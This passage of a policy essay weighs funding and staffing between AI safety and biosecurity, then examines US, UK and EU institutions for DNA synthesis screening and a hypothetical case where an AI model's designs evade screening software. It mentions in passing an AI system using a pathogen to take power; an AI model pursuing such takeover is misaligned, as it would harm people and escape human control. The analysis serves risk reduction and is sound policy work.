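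The same rule gives the opposite answer for Coefficient's money. Dividing 25% by $1 billion for AI and 2% by $150 million for biosecurity makes the next dollar nearly twice as valuable in AI. But this counts only Coefficient's spending. If other funders spend more than about $875 million a year on AI safety and none of them fund work on the worst biological risks, the next dollar does more in biosecurity. A funder could reasonably encourage people to move to biosecurity without changing its budgets.

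### What the 1–3% includes

One reader asked Cotra whether her figure for biology includes catastrophes that involve AI. She had taken it from Snyder-Beattie, and guessed that it includes people who use AI to make worse pathogens and release them on purpose or by accident, but leaves out an AI system that uses a pathogen while trying to take power. Respirators and other defenses would help in that case too, so she conceded that her comparison somewhat favors AI. She didn't think the effect was very large, because pathogens are only one way for an AI system to take over.

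Suppose pathogens account for a fifth of the AI risk, or 5 of the 25 percentage points. Counting those 5 points under biology instead lowers the AI total from 25 to 20 and raises the biology total from 2 to 7, so AI goes from 12.5 times as large a risk as biology to about three times. This changes the ratio a lot without changing what anyone's work achieves.

A respirator project that removed 1% of the 2 points and 0.5% of the 5 points would lower the total risk by 0.045 points. An AI policy project that removed 0.1% of the 25 points would lower it by 0.025 points, so the respirator project is better whichever column the 5 points are in. The ranking reverses only if someone leaves out the benefit against AI takeover, which cuts the respirator project's reduction to 0.02 points. A funder should count everything a project would prevent, however it classifies the risks.

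Another reader doubted that biology poses an existential risk at all, having found little evidence for one. Someone replied by pointing to mirror bacteria. The reader's doubt matters more to Cotra's advice than the accounting does, because if the biological risk were 0.2% instead of 2%, the next person in the model would achieve about six times as much in AI as in biosecurity.

### The case for staying with AI

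Powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and Coefficient gives that as a reason to speed up its AI grants. Short timelines also weaken the case for retraining, because someone who needs six months to learn a new field loses a quarter of a two-year window but only a twentieth of a ten-year one. With a two-year window, the advantage of 1.6 in the model falls to 1.2 if retraining takes six months. If it takes a year, the advantage falls to 0.8 and the person should stay in AI.

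But short timelines also make biosecurity more urgent. Snyder-Beattie wants to put his four-part defense plan in place in about two and a half years, and thinks even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify the hurry. Cotra says Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the risk already assumes that very capable AI will come soon.

AI also affects much more than extinction risk. The reader who asked about the 1–3% pointed out that work on AI could prevent a small group from seizing power, or help people get more of AI's benefits. If AI will largely determine how the future goes, that is a reason to work on it directly. Cotra agreed that this is a much stronger reason to choose AI for people who are moved by it and suited to the work. But she said that most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, where comparing the risks is fair.

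Biosecurity may also be unable to use much more money quickly. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its own growth, and that AI safety and biosecurity both have more promising projects than people. Part of the reason is that the biosecurity team, according to Snyder-Beattie, makes very few grants by waiting for applications. Instead, its staff do the first 5% or so of a project themselves to understand it, then look for someone to lead it.

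A shortage of leaders is a good argument against doubling the budget immediately, but it strengthens Cotra's case for moving people. Some projects could also use more money now. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that the organization's detection laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because of the cost of supplies. A respirator stockpile could use hundreds of millions of dollars once someone has organized the purchase.

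Some parts of biosecurity also receive substantial funding. In February 2026, The Pandemic Fund (2026) allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects that help countries prevent and prepare for pandemics, more than three times what Coefficient's biosecurity team has given this year. Cotra's claim about neglect applies best to engineered pathogens and worst cases, and someone who followed her advice into conventional pandemic preparedness might find the field already well staffed.

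### Which skills the work needs

Most of the projects that Coefficient, SecureBio and others have proposed or funded depend mainly on one kind of expertise.

| Main expertise | Examples |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Better misuse classifiers; safeguards that are harder to remove from a model |
| Biology | Limits on research into mirror life; trials of protective nasal sprays |
| Engineering and manufacturing | Cheap devices that check a respirator's filtration; air-disinfection units; respirator stockpiles |
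| Public administration and law | Screening laws; a system for reporting biological threats; government stockpiles |
| AI and biology together | Tests of whether AI helps experts; studies of which biological data a dangerous model would need |

Operations work can be so valuable that a good logistics manager may do more for outbreak detection than another geneticist. SecureBio plans to use the OpenAI Foundation's grant to cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from 14 days to three. Most of the improvement will come from faster transport, parallel laboratory work and better data processing. If infections double every three days, officials who hear of an outbreak 11 days sooner will face about one-thirteenth as many infections. Wiblin estimates that a similar gain from more sampling would cost about ten times as much.

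Few projects need expertise in both AI and biology, but those that do are important because they inform decisions about several ways to reduce the risk. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a grant to find out how well AI models' test scores reflect real laboratory ability. A machine-learning team couldn't design the laboratory work, and a biology team might choose the wrong models or use them badly. OpenAI has also paid the Nuclear Threat Initiative to set up an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. The people running that system would have to judge both what a model can do and whether it matters in a laboratory.

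### Where biology is a poor model for AI

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, argues that biosecurity and AI governance differ too much for lessons from biology to apply easily to AI. If he is right, a funder has less reason to merge its teams to save money on shared expertise.

Someone who has spent years working on transmission barriers will find little use for that knowledge in AI safety. A pathogen has to infect a body, which medicine has long studied, and a respirator can protect the lungs. An AI system could cause harm through computers, infrastructure, markets or politics as well as through biology, and there is no comparable place to put a filter against it.

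Some biosecurity policies also transfer to AI more easily than others. Countries have agreed to ban biological weapons, health agencies know which diseases to report and to whom, and laboratories have established safety rules. Manheim found nothing as mature for AI. A registry of AI incidents could copy disease reporting, but someone would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Biologists also have a personal reason to follow laboratory safety rules, since one who ignores them may be the first to get sick. An AI developer who skips a test usually faces no such danger, so AI rules need stronger outside enforcement.

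Part of his comparison is out of date. He thought AI safety received a few tens of millions of dollars a year at best, but Coefficient alone now expects to give more than $1 billion. The differences in how the two kinds of harm happen haven't changed.

A person who has written legislation, managed a supply chain or built an organization can use that experience in either field. Some methods from computer security also work in biosecurity. Coefficient wants to fund people who find and fix weaknesses in DNA screening, as security teams do for software. SecureBio will pay outside consultants to attack its detection system.

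Manheim leaves aside cases where the two risks interact. His argument gives funders a reason to keep separate specialist teams, but not to stop them from working together on pathogens designed with AI.

### A procedure for a funder

The funder should decide how much to spend on each lever before settling the split between causes. For each lever, staff estimate what the next few million dollars would achieve, as in the earlier $100 million example, and they fund the best option until another becomes better. The budget for AI or biosecurity is then the total given to its levers. A funder that fixes the two budgets first may pay for a mediocre AI project while a better respirator project goes unfunded.

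Each lever then needs one lead team. A sensible rule is to choose the team that would most easily spot a bad proposal.

| Work | Lead | Who else should comment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards inside AI models | AI team | Biosecurity, on which requests are dangerous |
| Synthesis screening | Biosecurity team | AI, on what design tools can produce |
| Laboratory controls | Biosecurity team | AI, on automation and access to models |
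| Respirators, clean air and detection | Biosecurity team, with engineers | AI, on unfamiliar genetic sequences |
| Tests of AI's biological abilities | One named person from either team | The other team |

The second team should have a deadline for comments but no veto, or every shared project will need two approvals. Coefficient now lets a typical grant go ahead with active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Unlike this table, it places misuse classifiers under biosecurity, which is fine as long as one of the teams reviews each application. Its biosecurity staff can redirect an application that suits another program better.

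Joint projects need a shared budget because each team may count only its own half of the benefit. Suppose a study costs $3 million and is worth $2 million to each team's goals. Neither team would pay for it alone, even though it is worth $4 million to them together. Each team should pay $1.5 million and claim $2 million of the benefit.

A single list of grants helps prevent double counting. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a page that predates the funder's change of name to Coefficient, lists a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield but gives the grant's focus area as AI risk. A grant can be listed in two places as long as only one team counts it in its total. Different funders should also avoid counting the same results. For its SecureBio grant, the OpenAI Foundation should claim the faster results and extra samples, not the whole detection system.

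Funders should count cash and donated services separately. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the UK government is putting £100 million into the laboratory, and that the two companies will add up to £200 million in computing credits and access to their models. The laboratory can't pay its staff with credits. A funder that records this as a £300 million budget might wrongly conclude that the laboratory doesn't need a grant for salaries or equipment.

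To find gaps, the funder should ask other funders what they have decided not to support. Sequencing-based detection, far-UVC and protection for agriculture are outside the main priorities of Coefficient's biosecurity call. The OpenAI Foundation has now paid for some detection work, but far-UVC and protection for agriculture may still lack funding.

The same review should also check for conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is a roughly 25% stake in OpenAI, and SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risk. SecureBio can spend this grant only on detection, and its AI team has separate leadership and budgets. Even so, a funder with no stake in an AI company could do a lot of good by paying for some of the model tests, so that evaluators depend less on the companies they evaluate.

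The funder should plan staffing separately from funding, since a move that makes sense for a person may not make sense for a budget. It could start by lending a few operations people from AI projects to biosecurity projects for six months, while keeping their old jobs open. If the biosecurity projects speed up, more people can follow. The funder should repeat the calculation as the field grows, because in the simple model, adding a second hundred people to work on the worst biological risks would make AI the better choice again.

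## Choosing which institution is responsible for which lever

Only a government can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, though a foundation can decide which of its teams funds work on screening. Governments have to choose which institution gets the power to require screening, and whether the rule belongs in AI policy, biological policy or both. The United States has tried both since 2023, which makes it a useful test case.

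### A biological rule in an order on AI

For years, the health department set US screening policy, which was not binding. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government make research funding conditional on using suppliers that screen. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead, because they would be easier to update and wouldn't need a regulator. Even these changed slowly, according to Epstein and colleagues. The department issued its guidance in 2010, a 2018 review stalled, and a second attempt took from August 2020 to October 2023.

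Seventeen days after the new guidance, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that made voluntary screening a condition of federal research funding. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* places the order's screening instructions in section 4.4(b). The White House science office (OSTP) had to write a screening framework, and funding agencies had to make researchers buy only from suppliers that followed it. NIST was to develop technical standards with industry, and the Department of Homeland Security was to design tests of whether screening worked.

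OSTP published the framework six months later. Concern about AI had led to a measure that biosecurity advisers had been recommending for almost 17 years. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* calls the purchasing condition a "strong incentive" to screen. The condition could influence most of the market, since *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded institutions make up about three quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA.

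The disadvantage was that a rule about DNA now depended on the politics of AI. The order also called for AI experts and weapons specialists to contribute to a report on AI's biological risks, but CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* asked whether ordinary life scientists would be involved too.

### Whether the revocation caused the delay

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and a replacement for the framework didn't appear until November 2026. The dates don't fit well with the idea that the revocation caused the gap.

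| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs the AI order |
| April 29, 2024 | OSTP publishes the framework, and revises it in September |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the AI order |
| April 26, 2025 | Planned start of the framework's first stage |
| May 5, 2025 | President Trump signs an order on biological research, EO 14292 |
| July 2025 | The administration's AI Action Plan supports screening |
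| August 2025 | OSTP misses its deadline for a new framework |
| November 2025 | The deadline passes for a strategy on privately funded buyers |
| November 5, 2026 | The White House issues the new policy, NSTM-6 |

The framework stayed in place after the order that created it was revoked. Three months later, in April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) was still telling suppliers in a compliance guide to prepare for the stricter rules due in October 2026. The May order interrupted the framework nine days after its first stage was due to start. Section 4(b) of that order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework. The health department's notice to suppliers, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also attributes the revision to the May order.

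The revocation probably did some harm. It cancelled the instructions behind the work at NIST and Homeland Security, and Mehta and Hopkins think it cast doubt on the framework's standing. But neither agency had finished its standards or tests in the nearly 15 months the AI order was in force, and NIST continued its work afterwards. In its response to the May order, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium reported that NIST's set of test sequences worked and that industry generally supported the pass marks (EBRC, 2025).

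The rule took OSTP six months under the AI order and 18 months under the biological one. This doesn't show that AI orders are generally faster, because there is only one case of each, under different presidents, and OSTP also had other work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the May order also gave OSTP 120 days to replace the policy on risky pathogen research.

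That second task shows that biological policy has its own political fights. The May order restricts gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* praises the parts on screening but warns that the order threatens research that protects people from disease. Scientists who oppose the research limits now have a reason to oppose the order that contains the screening rule.

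The same administration revoked the AI order and then supported screening in both its biological order and its AI plan, so the revoked order's subject may have mattered less than its legal form. A later administration can also revise NSTM-6, as NTI points out in its case for legislation. Concern about AI may be a good way to start a screening rule, but the rule needs its own law to last.

### Who holds each lever now

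| Lever | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI models | Developers decide; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models by agreement | Developers decide; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models |
| Synthesis screening | NIST sets standards, research funders impose penalties, and the FBI receives reports | The science and technology department publishes voluntary guidance | National authorities, if the Biotech Act passes |
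| Laboratory work | Health and agriculture agencies, with the FBI | Health and Safety Executive | National authorities |
| Stockpiles and disease detection | Health department | UK Health Security Agency | National governments, with the Commission's health emergency authority |

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most power over developers. A company with a general-purpose model in the strictest tier must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand information and impose fines. Neither the US federal government nor the UK has an equivalent power. But the AI Office has no authority over DNA suppliers, so the EU needs a separate law requiring them to screen orders.

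In the UK, one department is responsible for both the AI Security Institute and the screening guidance. Sharing a department should make it easy for staff to exchange information, but it doesn't give either group the power to compel anyone. For example, the guidance says suppliers should have customers update their details every 18 months, but suppliers are free to ignore this.

NIST similarly both tests AI models and runs a biosecurity program, described on its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* page. NTI wants Congress to have the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, write binding screening rules within a year of the law's enactment, and to have NIST test screening software. This division of work would suit NIST, which has technical staff but little enforcement experience. Commerce already controls exports of some of the same genetic material, and Mehta and Hopkins worry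 that suppliers could face two inconsistent sets of rules.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

A government could put biosecurity under AI governance, keep the two separate, or keep them separate except for a few tasks that they must do together.

| | AI governance absorbs biosecurity | Separate | Separate, with joint tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over the lever | Good over developers; needs new powers over suppliers and laboratories | Each body keeps its existing powers | The same, plus duties to warn and respond |
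| Technical competence | Good on models, weak on laboratories and equipment | Good in each field, weak where they meet | Good, if both sides have staff for the joint tasks |
| Speed | Fast while AI is a political priority | Slow when a new AI capability affects biology | Fast, if the tasks have deadlines |
| Survival when AI policy changes | Poor without a statute | Good | Good for the main rules, poor for the joint tasks |

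The best argument for moving biosecurity into an AI agency is that a single body could respond to a new AI capability by restricting the model and tightening screening on the same day, without negotiating with anyone. The 2023 order also suggests that AI policy can attract political attention that is hard to get for biosecurity. But most biosecurity work involves checking customers, inspecting laboratories and storing respirators. An AI agency would have to hire the people who already do this elsewhere, and their budget would then depend on what the next government thought about AI.

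Keeping biosecurity completely separate from AI governance works well for respirators and laboratory containment, where AI specialists have little to add. It works badly for screening software because the people who maintain it may not hear about a new design tool until it is public.

Joint tasks would address that problem without moving all of biosecurity under AI governance. They should include testing models' biological abilities, warning screening companies about capabilities that could defeat their software, and giving those companies access to models whose safeguards would otherwise block them. Officials could also advise on which biological data to keep out of AI training. Each task needs one lead agency, or each side may wait for the other to act.

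Joint tasks are also fragile because they need both partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new president has a 30% chance of dismantling AI policy and, independently, a 10% chance of dismantling biological policy. After two changes of president, a screening rule has a 49% chance of surviving within AI policy and an 81% chance within biological policy, but a joint task has only a 40% chance. So it makes sense to keep these tasks few and to write them into the screening law. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill could be a place to start because, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, it would order a government-wide assessment of biosecurity authorities.

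For screening and tests of AI models, separate institutions with joint tasks look like the best of the three arrangements. For most other biosecurity work, plain separation is simpler and probably good enough.

### When to trust support from AI companies

Screening costs suppliers money on every order but costs an AI developer almost nothing, so a developer's endorsement of mandatory screening is weak evidence by itself.

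Support from the companies that would pay is more convincing. Some DNA makers signed the Foundation for American Innovation's June letter, and NTI reports that major US synthesis companies support legislation covering the whole market. AI companies did not start this campaign, since seven DNA companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The DNA companies had reason to fear that one disaster involving synthetic DNA would damage the market for all of them.

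Even so, officials should be more cautious about suppliers' views on how strict the checks should be. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automated check that was faster and cheaper than human review but less thorough. They withdrew it within months, after critics argued that many companies already did better.

An AI company's support for screening deserves more weight if the company gives something up, such as money or information about its models. That support may be a distraction if the company opposes comparable duties for itself or cites screening as a reason to relax its own safeguards. The June letter contains no requests to AI developers, so it doesn't show whether a company's support is a distraction.

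The signatories can reasonably reply that they limited the letter to one measure, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes as a rare point of consensus, and that a demand for model regulation would probably have lost them some signatures. Supporting one rule doesn't imply opposing another. Developers can also point to what they already spend on safeguards. But a company can cut voluntary spending whenever it likes, so its response to a bill that would bind it is more informative than its signature on this letter.

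Legislators could also charge developers of the most capable models a fee for the part of screening that AI makes harder. The fee could fund NIST's tests with AI-designed sequences, while suppliers continued to pay for ordinary checks. EBRC wants the government to fund NIST to work with industry, and NSTM-6 gives NIST new duties without assured funding. Developers' support for screening would be much more credible if they also supported such a fee.

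### Signs that the boundary is wrong

Some tasks aren't assigned to any institution. For years, no US agency maintained an official list of sequences of concern, and companies told the health department in 2020 that this made screening inconsistent. In its 2023 guidance, the department conceded that a full database might not exist and encouraged industry to develop one. NIST now has the job. In other countries, nobody may be responsible for screening. Zakaria and colleagues find that many suppliers in low- and middle-income countries have no mandate to screen because their governments haven't yet considered the subject, not because anyone actively opposes one.

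Conflicting rules are another sign. A 2004 US law made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, but its definition arguably also covered the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an innocent order could implicate them in a felony with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The 2023 guidance covered every sequence unique to a listed pathogen, while the final 2024 framework covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity, so a supplier would have flagged a harmless gene from a listed virus under the first but not the second. After the May 2025 order, researchers told Epstein and colleagues they were confused about which document applied.

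The most worrying case is when evaluators find a danger that nobody has to fix. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill disguised orders related to a controlled virus. The industry consortium called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Whoever was right, no agency had a duty to repeat the test or the power to make suppliers improve. The UK's AI Security Institute could face the same problem if it found a model helped people get past screening. It could warn the developer and the suppliers, but it couldn't require either to act.

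### A worked case: AI weakens screening

The closest real example is the gap in screening software that researchers reported in October 2025. The team included scientists from Microsoft, two large DNA makers and organizations that develop screening tools. Epstein and colleagues report that, after the team helped develop a software patch, screening caught all but 3% of the dangerous sequences in a second attempt. The repair was quick partly because the people who found the problem were working with people who could fix it. They worked together voluntarily, and the next team to find a gap might not have those contacts.

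Suppose an AI developer finds that an unreleased model can produce designs that current screening software often misses. Under the arrangement with joint tasks, the repair would go roughly like this:

| Step | Who should act | Likely weakness today |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer's testers, or a government AI institute | Testers may not check for effects on screening |
| Warning | The developer tells NIST and screening companies privately | No general US duty to warn them |
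| Temporary limit | The developer withholds the capability | Depends on the developer's own decision |
| Confirmation | NIST, with biologists and AI specialists | Uncertain funding |
| Repair | Screening companies update their software | The update may flag too many harmless orders |
| Installation | Suppliers, with checks by NIST | NSTM-6 doesn't cover suppliers with only private customers |
| Publication | The researchers, after consulting NIST | Too much detail could help attackers |

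The temporary limit has to last until suppliers install the update. If the developer waits 60 days and the repair takes 90, attackers have 30 days to use the model while screening is weak. A US agency could ask for another 30 days but probably couldn't require them. The EU's AI Office has more leverage if the capability counts as a systemic risk. For an open-weight model, the warning has to come before release.

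Getting suppliers to install an update may matter more than improving the update. Suppose the old screening software misses 40% of the new designs, the updated software misses 3%, and 80% of suppliers install the update. An attacker who picks a supplier at random gets past screening 10.4% of the time, and about three quarters of those successes come from suppliers that didn't update. Improving the updated software so that it misses only 1% would lower the attacker's chance to 8.8%. Getting 95% of suppliers to install the existing update would lower it to 4.9%.

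Improving the software takes AI expertise, but an institution needs authority over suppliers to get them to install it. NIST could refuse to certify suppliers that hadn't updated, which would matter to any with federally funded customers. Benchtop machines that need permission for each job should benefit as soon as the screening service installs the update, but older machines that work without permission would not. To reach those machines and the suppliers with only private customers, the government would need the broader law that Congress has yet to pass.
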